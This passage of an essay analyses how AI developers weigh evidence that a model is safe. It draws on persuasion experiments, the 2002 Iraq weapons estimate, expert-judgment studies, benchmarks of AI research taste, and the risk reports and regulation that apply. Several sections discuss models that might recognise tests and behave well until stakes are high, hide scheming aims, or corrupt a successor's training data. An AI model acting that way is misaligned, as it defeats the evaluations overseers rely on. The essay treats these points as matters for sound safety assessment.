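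A committee that must defend its conclusion may be more prone to this error. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger, in *Accountability* (1989), found that people who expected to have to justify their predictions relied more on both the relevant and the irrelevant information, so the dilution grew.

More recent experiments tested arguments that were weak but relevant. *The paradox of argument strength* (Obermaier and Koch, 2024) reports four studies in which a total of 566 people read a short text in favour of a public project or a medical check-up and then rated it on a five-point scale. Some read one strong argument, and others read the same argument after three or four weaker ones. In the railway study, the strong argument was that passengers would save 30 minutes, and the weak ones were that the ride would be quieter, with fewer curves and less vibration.

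| Proposal | Strong argument alone | With clearly weak arguments | With moderate arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New railway line | 3.75 | 3.47 | not tested |
| Swimming pool renovation | 4.32 | 4.04 | not tested |
| Health check-up | 3.56 | 3.11 | 4.07 |
| Cultural centre renovation | 3.88 | not tested | 4.22 |

Adding clearly weak arguments lowered support by a third to a half of a standard deviation, while adding moderate ones raised it by about half a standard deviation.

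The cultural centre is in the last column only because Obermaier and Koch reclassified its arguments, which they had meant to be weak, after readers rated them as fairly strong. The health study is better evidence, because it tested both kinds of argument against the same strong one and Obermaier and Koch had predicted the result. The weak arguments always came first, so the effect might differ in another order.

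The results are consistent with readers averaging the reasons. A quieter train is a small extra benefit, so mentioning it shouldn't make the line less attractive, but it does lower the average quality of the reasons. Readers may also have sensibly inferred that a politician who mentions scratched tiles might have run out of better reasons, much as Mowshowitz became less confident when Anthropic's arguments turned out weaker than he expected.

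Obermaier and Koch suggest omitting weak arguments. This is good advice for persuading people, but it is dangerous in a risk report. A developer that drops its weakest favourable findings makes its case look stronger than the evidence supports, and readers can't tell how much it left out. A summary could instead lead with the strongest findings, with a complete list in an appendix.

### Two errors in one list

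Suppose a developer lists one strong finding, with a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of safety, and three entries that all restate a single weak finding with a ratio of 1.5. The two findings are conditionally independent, and the reader starts with a 20% probability that the model is unsafe. These figures are invented. Averaging here means taking the geometric mean of the four ratios, which is only a crude model of what people do.

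| How the reader treats the four entries | Joint likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts the repeated finding once | 15 | 1.6% |
| Multiplies all four | 34 | 0.7% |
| Averages all four | 2.4 | 9.4% |

Someone who ignores the repetition gets less than half the correct probability of danger, and someone who averages gets almost six times the correct figure. A reader could make both errors, but we have no reason to expect them to cancel out. In the experiments, moderately strong arguments added to the case, so repeating a moderately strong finding will probably make a list too persuasive, while adding trivial findings is more likely to make it too weak. We therefore can't tell from a list's length whether readers will give it too much weight or too little.

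Scoring each finding and adding up the scores with equal weights, as Dawes did, would prevent the averaging but worsen the effect of the repetition, because the weak finding would account for three of the four scores.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons

Experienced analysts made some of these mistakes when they assessed Iraq's weapons programmes. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for policymakers, which concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion in March 2003, investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. In 2004 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published a report on what had gone wrong, and in 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb published another.

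The conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme rested on several indicators. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, magnets, high-speed balancing machines and machine tools. All of them could have been useful for building centrifuges to enrich uranium, but they also had other uses. Experts at the Department of Energy thought, correctly, that the tubes, the most important indicator, were probably for conventional rockets. The department still agreed with the conclusion because it found the other indicators sufficient. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented.

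The conclusion about biological weapons relied heavily on one person, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball. He had told German intelligence about mobile laboratories for making such weapons, and a US military intelligence service circulated nearly 100 reports based on what he said. Silberman and Robb's commission found that Curveball had supplied virtually all the agencies' information about the laboratories and made it up. A few other sources appeared to confirm the story, but military intelligence had already issued a notice that one of them was a fabricator.

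The commission also criticised the daily intelligence briefings for the president and other senior officials. Their alarming headlines and constant repetition made it seem that many reports confirmed one another, when there were very few sources. The officials were in much the same position as Enke and Zimmermann's second group, except that nobody had told them how the messages overlapped.

Analysts assessing Iraq's chemical weapons used one uncertain judgment as a premise for the next. They saw a type of tanker truck at ammunition depots and concluded that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. They then inferred from these apparent movements that Iraq had resumed production and that its stockpile had grown. But the trucks also had innocent uses, and satellites had begun photographing the sites more often, so some of the apparent increase in activity may have come from the additional photographs.

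The Senate committee called this problem "layering", and criticised analysts for not carrying the uncertainty of earlier judgments forward into later ones. If each of three successive steps is 80% likely to be right if the earlier steps are right, there is only about a 51% chance that all three are right. An analyst who treats each step as settled will still be 80% confident in the conclusion.

The agencies also discounted evidence on the other side. Iraq had concealed weapons programmes from inspectors in the 1990s, so analysts tended to treat denials and missing evidence as signs of skilful concealment. The Silberman-Robb commission found that analysts accepted information that fitted the prevailing theory and rejected information that contradicted it. Some suspicion was justified, because an Iraq with hidden weapons would also have denied having them. Its denials were therefore only weak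 evidence that it had no weapons, but they still weren't evidence that it had them.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006) that better analysis would probably still have concluded that Iraq had active weapons programmes, but with much less certainty. Iraq had already used chemical weapons, and inspectors had found after the 1991 Gulf War that its nuclear programme was more advanced than intelligence agencies had expected.

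AI risk assessment has a similar structure in some respects. When Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, it reuses its earlier claim that models lack strong covert capabilities, much as the estimate reused earlier judgments. A single AI judge can supply the results of many tests, as Curveball supplied many reports. Anthropic also first explained unwelcome evidence from its cybersecurity incidents in a reassuring way, by saying that the models believed they were in a simulation.

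But Anthropic later withdrew that explanation after running an experiment, and raised its risk rating. AI developers can rerun a model from the same point and change one part of its input, which analysts could never do with a foreign government. Developers also have full access to the model, though they don't understand its internal workings well. But unlike the analysts, they are assessing their own products and stand to profit from the answer.

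The analysts saw little evidence of weapons in Iraq and inferred that they were hidden, whereas the likely mistake with AI is to read a model's clean record too generously and infer that the model is safe. But a reader who is convinced that a model is scheming can repeat the analysts' mistake by treating every clean test as proof of how well the model hides. Investigators eventually searched Iraq and settled the question. Nobody can yet search a model for its aims with comparable confidence, so a similar error about AI could last much longer.

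### Structured methods under test

Intelligence agencies had a method for avoiding such errors before the Iraq estimate. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses to counter people's tendency to seek support for their favourite explanation. Analysts write the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. They mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation, then favour the explanation with the least evidence against it.

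The method makes analysts consider alternatives, but it can discard useful evidence. In the earlier example of ten independent checks, an analyst might well set aside each pass as consistent with both a safe and an unsafe model, even though the ten passes together had a likelihood ratio of 1,024. The table also has no place to record that two rows share a cause.

Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel tested the method in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019). They randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a problem for which probability theory gave a correct answer. The analysts trained in the method didn't follow all its steps. The evidence was mixed on whether it reduced confirmation bias, and there were signs that it might make judgments less consistent and less accurate.

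*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared the probabilities that trained and untrained analysts gave. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate. The two papers seem to report on the same analysts, so they shouldn't count as two separate failures of the method.

Mandel and colleagues had more success applying statistical methods to the analysts' finished estimates. The probabilities of explanations that exclude one another and cover every possibility must add up to 100%, but the analysts' often didn't. The researchers first adjusted each person's figures to total 100%. For instance, if someone gave four explanations 40%, 30%, 30% and 40%, subtracting ten points from each would reduce the total from 140% to 100%. The researchers then averaged the adjusted figures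 across analysts. Together, the two steps reduced the mean error by 61%.

The exercise gave every analyst the correct information needed to solve the problem. Averaging would help much less if ten assessors of an AI model all trusted the same faulty test. Still, a developer could, with little effort, ask its reviewers to separately assign probabilities to the same explanations, check that each reviewer's probabilities sum to 100%, and publish the average and the spread.

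A 1973 study of likelihood estimates by David Gustafson and colleagues also supports having people make their own estimates before they talk. Participants estimated likelihood ratios that could be checked against real data, such as how much more likely a person of a given height was to be a man than a woman. Groups whose members estimated alone, discussed the question and then estimated alone again were the most accurate. Groups that only exchanged written estimates did worse, so the discussion seems to have helped.

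*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Joaquín Navajas and colleagues, 2018) reports a much larger experiment. More than 5,000 people answered general-knowledge questions alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. Because everyone answered alone first, the experiment can't show how much answering alone contributed to the result.

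### What discussion did for safety researchers

The evidence from AI safety is less encouraging. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten safety researchers to judge 135 research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for 45 prompts. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first separately and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Nobody knows which proposals were better, so Baig and colleagues measured how often each researcher's preferences matched those of the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion.

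| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Choosing at random would give 50%. Discussion didn't improve agreement overall, and the rise from 59% to 68% among confident judgments could easily be due to chance, since it is based on 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after. Baig and colleagues recommend combining discussion with a filter for strong confidence. Agreement rose to 83% when they also required a gap of at least two points between the scores, but that left only about 20 comparisons.

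The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which discussion can correct. In another 23%, they had different expectations about how AI systems behave, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A verdict about risk also depends on judgments of the last two kinds, so a committee that reports agreement without its members' original scores leaves out useful information.

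### AI models as weighers of evidence

Developers could ask AI models to do the weighing instead. Baig and colleagues tested this with 92 pairs of proposals for which a confident researcher had a clear preference. They estimated other experienced researchers would agree with that preference 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best of the 19 models they tested, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Each model's margin of error was about ±10 percentage points.

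Irrelevant features affected the models' answers. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Moving from 50% to 75% should take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs that came from different prompts, which implies that it matched the researcher on only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. Removing the prompt raised models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

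More thinking raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%, but the other models didn't improve consistently. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 used few words of reasoning and couldn't search the web.

Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this task, although both were among the leading models on general tests of autonomous work. The lowest score of any model was about 41%. With only 92 pairs, a score somewhat below 50% may be bad luck, but it could also come from a consistent preference for something the researchers disliked. In that case, asking the model more often would only repeat the mistake.

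Models do much better when they can gather evidence and see the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed each experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the outcome, and the model then decided what to try next. The best human attempts used 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to match them (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The human baseline came from 24 experts, with at least two on each problem.

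The two benchmarks measure different abilities. In TasteVal, a poor idea produces a poor score, so the model can notice and change course, while in TASTE it must judge a proposal without trying it. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of the second ability, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals and conference reviewers' soundness scores as the standard. None of these tests requires a model to combine conflicting indicators about whether another model is safe. On present evidence, a developer has better reason to let an AI model design the next experiment than to accept its opinion of the ten findings already on the list.

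## From an agreed direction to a decision to deploy

Two people can agree on how strongly the evidence suggests a model is safe and still disagree about whether to release it. The confidence they need depends on how much harm a mistake would do and what would be lost by waiting.

Write p for the probability that the model is unsafe, L for the net harm of releasing an unsafe model, and B for the benefit lost by holding back a safe one. Releasing the model is better on average than waiting if

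p × L < (1 − p) × B,

which means that the odds of "unsafe" must be below B / L. To get there, the evidence must supply a joint likelihood ratio in favour of safety of at least

(prior odds of "unsafe") × L / B.

The table applies this to a reader who starts with a 20% probability that the model is unsafe. The ratios of harm to benefit are invented.

| Decision | L / B | Highest acceptable probability of "unsafe" | Joint ratio needed | Independent indicators needed, at a ratio of 2 each |
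| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A small trial that staff can stop | 10 | 9% | 2.5 | 2 |
| A public release | 1,000 | 0.1% | 250 | 8 |
| Publishing the model's parameters, which nobody can recall | 100,000 | 0.001% | 25,000 | 15 |

A developer with eight such indicators has enough evidence for the trial and the public release, but far too little to publish the parameters.

B covers only the benefit lost during the delay. If a month's wait would let the developer run a test that settles the question, B is one month of benefit. A developer that counts a year's benefit instead will accept a joint ratio 12 times too small. L should include harm to people outside the company, who had no say in the decision.

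Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concludes that the company's development and deployment to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because the risks were low and its position let it do useful things. That summary quantifies neither the risk nor the benefit. Anthropic also distinguishes between the risk its systems add to that from other developers and the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The two can differ greatly. If five companies offer models that would each enable the same attack, withdrawing any one of them hardly changes the danger, so each company can truthfully call its own contribution small.

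### From 20% to 0.1%

For the public release, the reader has to move from odds of 1 to 4 that the model is unsafe to odds of 1 to 999, which requires a joint ratio of about 250. Eight independent indicators with a ratio of 2 each give 256, which is just enough.

Suppose a fraction c of unsafe models has a shared failure and would produce each favourable result as often as a safe model. The ratio from eight indicators is then 1 / (c + (1 − c) / 256). The ratio can't exceed 1/c however many indicators there are, so if c is 0.4% or more, no number of indicators is enough. For eight to be enough, c must be below about 0.01%, or one unsafe model in 10,000.

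| Share of unsafe models with the shared failure | Joint ratio from eight indicators | Probability of "unsafe" | Indicators needed to reach 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 256 | 0.10% | 8 |
| 0.1% | 204 | 0.12% | 9 |
| 0.3% | 145 | 0.17% | 10 |
| 0.4% | 127 | 0.20% | 18 |
| 1% | 72 | 0.35% | No number is enough |
| 10% | 9.7 | 2.5% | No number is enough |

A developer that starts at 20% and claims to have reached 0.1% with such evidence is also claiming that fewer than one unsafe model in 250 could pass the whole set of tests. Few people would say that about present evaluations if asked directly.

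The required ratio also depends on the prior. A reader who starts at 50% needs a ratio of about 1,000, and one who starts at 2% needs about 20.

### What people take "very low" to mean

Developers usually express the result in words instead of a probability, and people interpret such words very differently. In 1951 American intelligence officials called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant a probability of about 65%. As he recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase had meant anything from 20% to 80%.

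The problem is at least as bad for small risks. European guidance on medicines defines "rare" side effects as those that affect between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 patients. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, asked people taking statins to estimate their chance of pancreatitis. Those who read that it was rare estimated 18% on average. Those who saw a number estimated about 2%, which was far closer but still much too high.

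Some organisations publish definitions, but these don't match one another.

| Phrase | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | US intelligence agencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| The lowest category | 0–1% | 1–5% |

Definitions also help only if readers use them. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) found that readers interpreted the panel's probability phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended, for example by taking "very unlikely" to mean something more probable. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase worked better than giving readers a separate table of definitions.

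Neither scale in the table would be much use for catastrophic risk. The climate panel's lowest category includes both a 1% risk and a risk of one in 10 million, and the smaller might be acceptable when the larger is not.

In its February report, Anthropic rated two of its four kinds of catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible", one "very low", and one "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The summary of these ratings gives no probabilities. For sabotage, Anthropic describes two situations that help clarify its terms. It would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely" if models couldn't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed all their work, and "highly plausible" if models did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. Anthropic also gives a size for the harm it has in mind, such as a relative increase of at least 50% in the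 likelihood of a global catastrophe, but the absolute size of that increase depends on the original likelihood.

Mowshowitz finds no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium" in the August report either, so he calls the conclusion "kind of vibey". He leans towards "medium", while Anthropic thought the evidence might still support "very low". Without definitions, nobody can tell whether they disagree about the danger or about what the words mean. Mowshowitz also notes that the August report changed one of February's ratings from "very low" to "low", which readers can't interpret without knowing where the boundary lies.

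Other developers' frameworks tend to define the harm more carefully than its probability. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets capability levels that require safeguards, but doesn't specify an acceptable probability of severe harm.

### "No evidence that it has" and "evidence that it hasn't"

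A developer that has run no tests can truthfully say that it has no evidence its model has crossed a danger threshold. To show that the model hasn't crossed it, the developer needs a result that a model over the threshold would probably not produce.

Medical researchers make this distinction when they test whether a cheaper drug is about as good as an established one. They decide beforehand how much worse the new drug may be, and the whole confidence interval for the difference must lie on the acceptable side of that margin. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a very small trial could find none even if the new drug were much worse.

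Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a doubling of the earlier pace of progress. The public August report put the company below that threshold. In its November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

That reading is reasonable by the standard of the drug trial. An indicator that implied an acceleration of 1.97 can't rule out a true value above 2. METR's later estimate, with its interval of 1.5 to 2.8, would neither prove nor rule out that the threshold had been crossed, even if it had used the policy's baseline.

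Some of the evidence was purely directional. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production software. This suggests faster research, but it is as consistent with a 1.3x speedup as with a 3x one, because a team that writes code faster may still have to wait for experiments.

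METR's two conclusions are compatible because a company could cross the threshold by doubling its pace and still be far from catastrophe. According to passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the August report, Anthropic treats a doubling as "a potential early warning". The danger that matters most for its decisions is that AI's contribution to AI research will compound, producing the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in scale within a year.

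Anthropic had something closer to evidence that its models had not reached full automation. It built a test, CoBench, from technical problems that its staff had already solved, and measured how often a model could find the root cause. The company thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Model 2, its most capable system, scored 62.8%. How strongly this counts against full automation depends on how often a model that could replace the staff would score so low, for instance because testers failed to draw out its full ability. The test can't show whether research has doubled in speed, which could happen long before a model replaces everyone.

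The wording of a threshold also determines whether doubt counts for or against the company. Cotra points out that Anthropic's policy requires only that the acceleration be "plausibly attributable" to AI. According to Brinsa, METR judged that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026, a figure METR called subjective. This uncertainty would keep the company below a threshold that required proof of the cause, but a plausible case is enough to meet Anthropic's.

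An early warning should generally prompt action even when the probability of a crossing is low. Suppose that taking unnecessary precautions causes a loss of 1 unit, and taking necessary ones too late causes a loss of 20. The company should then act once the probability of a crossing exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. A crossing described as "plausible" surely has at least that probability.

The harm from acting late depends on how fast progress accelerates after the crossing. Cotra estimates that software would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress, because training also depends on computing power. Finding those improvements takes experiments as well as labour, so in Cotra's simple model researchers' effective labour must grow by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Keeping up the new pace as the easy ideas run out takes more, perhaps ten times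 the labour. Cotra expects better models to speed up researchers further, and a naive extrapolation of that loop gives superintelligence within a year. These estimates are very uncertain, but if they are roughly right, a company that waits six months for proof could lose most of its time to prepare.

### A risk model with numbers in it

Some researchers think developers should replace verbal judgments with numerical estimates. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine attack scenarios. They split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage from a success. They then applied the method of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, in which experts judge how benchmark scores shift each factor. They used two cybersecurity benchmarks,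 Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators of AI capability. They took estimates from people and from language models playing the part of experts, and combined them into a distribution for annual economic damage.

Multiplying the factors shows how small changes combine. In an invented example, 20 groups each make five attempts a year, 10% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, so the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 30 groups, eight attempts, 15% and $1.2 million, the expected damage more than quadruples to about $43 million, although no single factor grows by more than 60%. A list of benchmark results that all pointed towards "somewhat more dangerous" would not reveal the size of this increase.

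In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time increased the modeled risk. The estimates rose significantly again for an AI that could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. All four factors contributed, and AI didn't consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effects for one scenario in two rounds, with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attacks, than about probabilities, and their estimates spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder. The language models' probabilities were similar to the experts', but the models often predicted much smaller effects on quantities. Their estimates were also less uncertain, especially for more capable AI. Developers who used the models to save time might therefore get lower and more confident estimates than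 experts would give, especially for the more capable AI that experts know least about.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They argue that publishing the numbers is still useful because it lets experts see exactly where they disagree, which a word such as "low" does not. They also criticise the common practice of tying safeguards to capability thresholds, because a developer that never estimates the risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce it.

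There is better evidence for numerical estimates in geopolitical forecasting. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts to the categories that intelligence analysts use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, so the forecasters' finer distinctions had contained information. But those questions resolved within months or a few years, and forecasters could learn from their mistakes. Nobody has had that practice with catastrophes caused by misaligned AI.

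### What Graydon and Holloway found

A number can also look more reliable than the judgment behind it. If an assessor picks 0.3% because it feels about right, a reader may assume somebody measured it, and later calculations may carry it forward to two decimal places.

Safety engineers have tried for years to calculate how confident a reader should be in a structured safety argument. Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed such methods for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They examined 12, by Rushby's (2017) count. Some use Bayesian networks and others use Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets people leave part of their belief uncommitted. Graydon and Holloway knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results when working engineers used them. Proponents seldom ran controlled experiments or checked their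 methods against historical cases, and usually offered one example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer.

Graydon and Holloway then altered such examples and found that the methods could also give implausible answers. Suppose, for example, that a safety argument covers ten hazards, and a method averages the confidence in each. If engineers are 99% confident about nine hazards and have no evidence about the tenth, the average is about 89%, which looks high. But the system is only as safe as its control of the tenth hazard. Adding up the doubts, as Barrett and colleagues did, avoids this particular mistake, because having no confidence in one necessary part leaves no guaranteed confidence in the whole.

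This criticism is a reason to test quantitative methods before relying on them, but it applies to verbal judgment too. An assessor who reads about ten hazards and writes "low risk" may have averaged them similarly, without leaving a calculation for readers to check. The criticism also applies more to some AI risks than to others. Researchers could correct a model of cybercrime by comparing it with attacks and losses recorded over the next few years, but they can't do this for a model of misalignment, the risk for which developers rely most on directional indicators.

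### Between a word and a number

A developer that doesn't trust a single number can give a range and show which assumptions it depends on. In this invented example, the developer has the same eight favourable indicators. Its central assumptions are a 20% prior probability that the model is unsafe, a ratio of 2 for each indicator, and a shared failure in 1% of unsafe models. Together, these give a 0.35% probability that the model is unsafe. The table changes one assumption at a time.

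| Assumption | Favourable value | Result | Unfavourable value | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior probability of "unsafe" | 5% | 0.07% | 40% | 0.9% |
| Ratio for each indicator | 3 | 0.25% | 1.5 | 1.2% |
| Unsafe models with the shared failure | 0.1% | 0.12% | 5% | 1.3% |

With all three favourable values the probability is about 0.006%, and with all three unfavourable ones it is about 5.5%. The exercise is still useful to the developer despite this nearly thousandfold range. It shows that the developer can't honestly claim to be below 0.1% unless it defends a low prior or makes several favourable assumptions together. It also helps the developer decide what to work on, because ruling out most of the shared failures would lower the central estimate from 0.35% to 0.12%, while making every indicator 50% stronger would lower it only to 0.25%.

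The probability of a shared failure is the most useful figure to publish, even as a rough upper limit. A developer might write that its conclusion holds only if fewer than one in 300 unsafe models could recognise its tests and behave well in all of them, and then explain why it believes the rate is that low. Critics could challenge the claim directly, and researchers could look for evidence about it. A developer that is too embarrassed to publish the claim should probably weaken its conclusion.

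Developers that prefer words to numbers could at least define them, for example by stating that "very low" means less than one chance in 10,000 per year of a specified harm. Assessors could then dispute the rating without having to guess what it means.

### What the law requires

No rule described here requires a developer to give a numerical probability of catastrophe. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, comes closest. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to estimating the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they may do so in numbers or in words. One of the code's examples of an acceptable estimate pairs "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high".

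The code is stricter about how signatories use the estimate. They must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and allow a safety margin for the limitations of their tests. They may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable, and they must explain why and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. To describe those conditions properly, a developer would have to name its shared failures.

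California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk and when they would act on it. They must also publish summaries of their assessments when they release a new model. The law covers a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It leaves developers to decide how probable a risk must be to count as material.

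Anthropic says in its February report that it uses "catastrophic risk" to mean existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and that it covers the statutory definition in separate documents. So readers shouldn't take its "very low" to include accidents that kill 60 people.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A vague rating is hard to prove false, so this rule may encourage developers to stay vague unless a regulator insists on definitions. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and auditors can check a claim such as "below one in 10,000" much more easily than a rating of "very low".

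### Releasing in stages

A developer can build confidence in stages by starting with a release that it can reverse. In the first table, a small trial needed a joint ratio of only 2.5. Two indicators with a ratio of 2 each lower the probability of "unsafe" from 20% to 5.9%, which is enough to begin the trial. If the trial would expose half of all unsafe models and finds nothing, the probability drops to about 3%. The developer still needs five more indicators with a ratio of 2 before a public release. The standard for that release is unchanged, but the trial has supplied some of the evidence while less was at stake.

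Anthropic did something like this with Model 2. Mowshowitz reports that the company first deployed it on a limited basis, in parts of the company with better controls, after a shorter review than a full risk report involves. The evidence at that point comes mostly from earlier versions of the model. Mowshowitz approves of the precaution but suggests that the main review should perhaps come before widespread internal use, since that may be the most dangerous stage. Anthropic doesn't plan to release Model 2 publicly, though Axios reports that the company isn't slowing development broadly.

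Staged deployment helps only with harm that appears early and that the developer can undo. The developer can withdraw a model from customers within hours, but can't recall parameters that someone has copied. If a model has corrupted its successor's training data, switching the model off doesn't repair the successor. A model that behaves well until the stakes are high would also pass every early stage, for the same reason it passed the tests before deployment.

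Using a model only inside the company may not be a small step either. Brinsa points out that an internal model can help build the next one before outsiders know the first exists. Internal use may be the deployment that matters most for the danger from automated research, and the developer should set the confidence it requires accordingly. The developer should also decide before each stage which results would make it stop, because a model is harder to withdraw once customers and staff depend on it.
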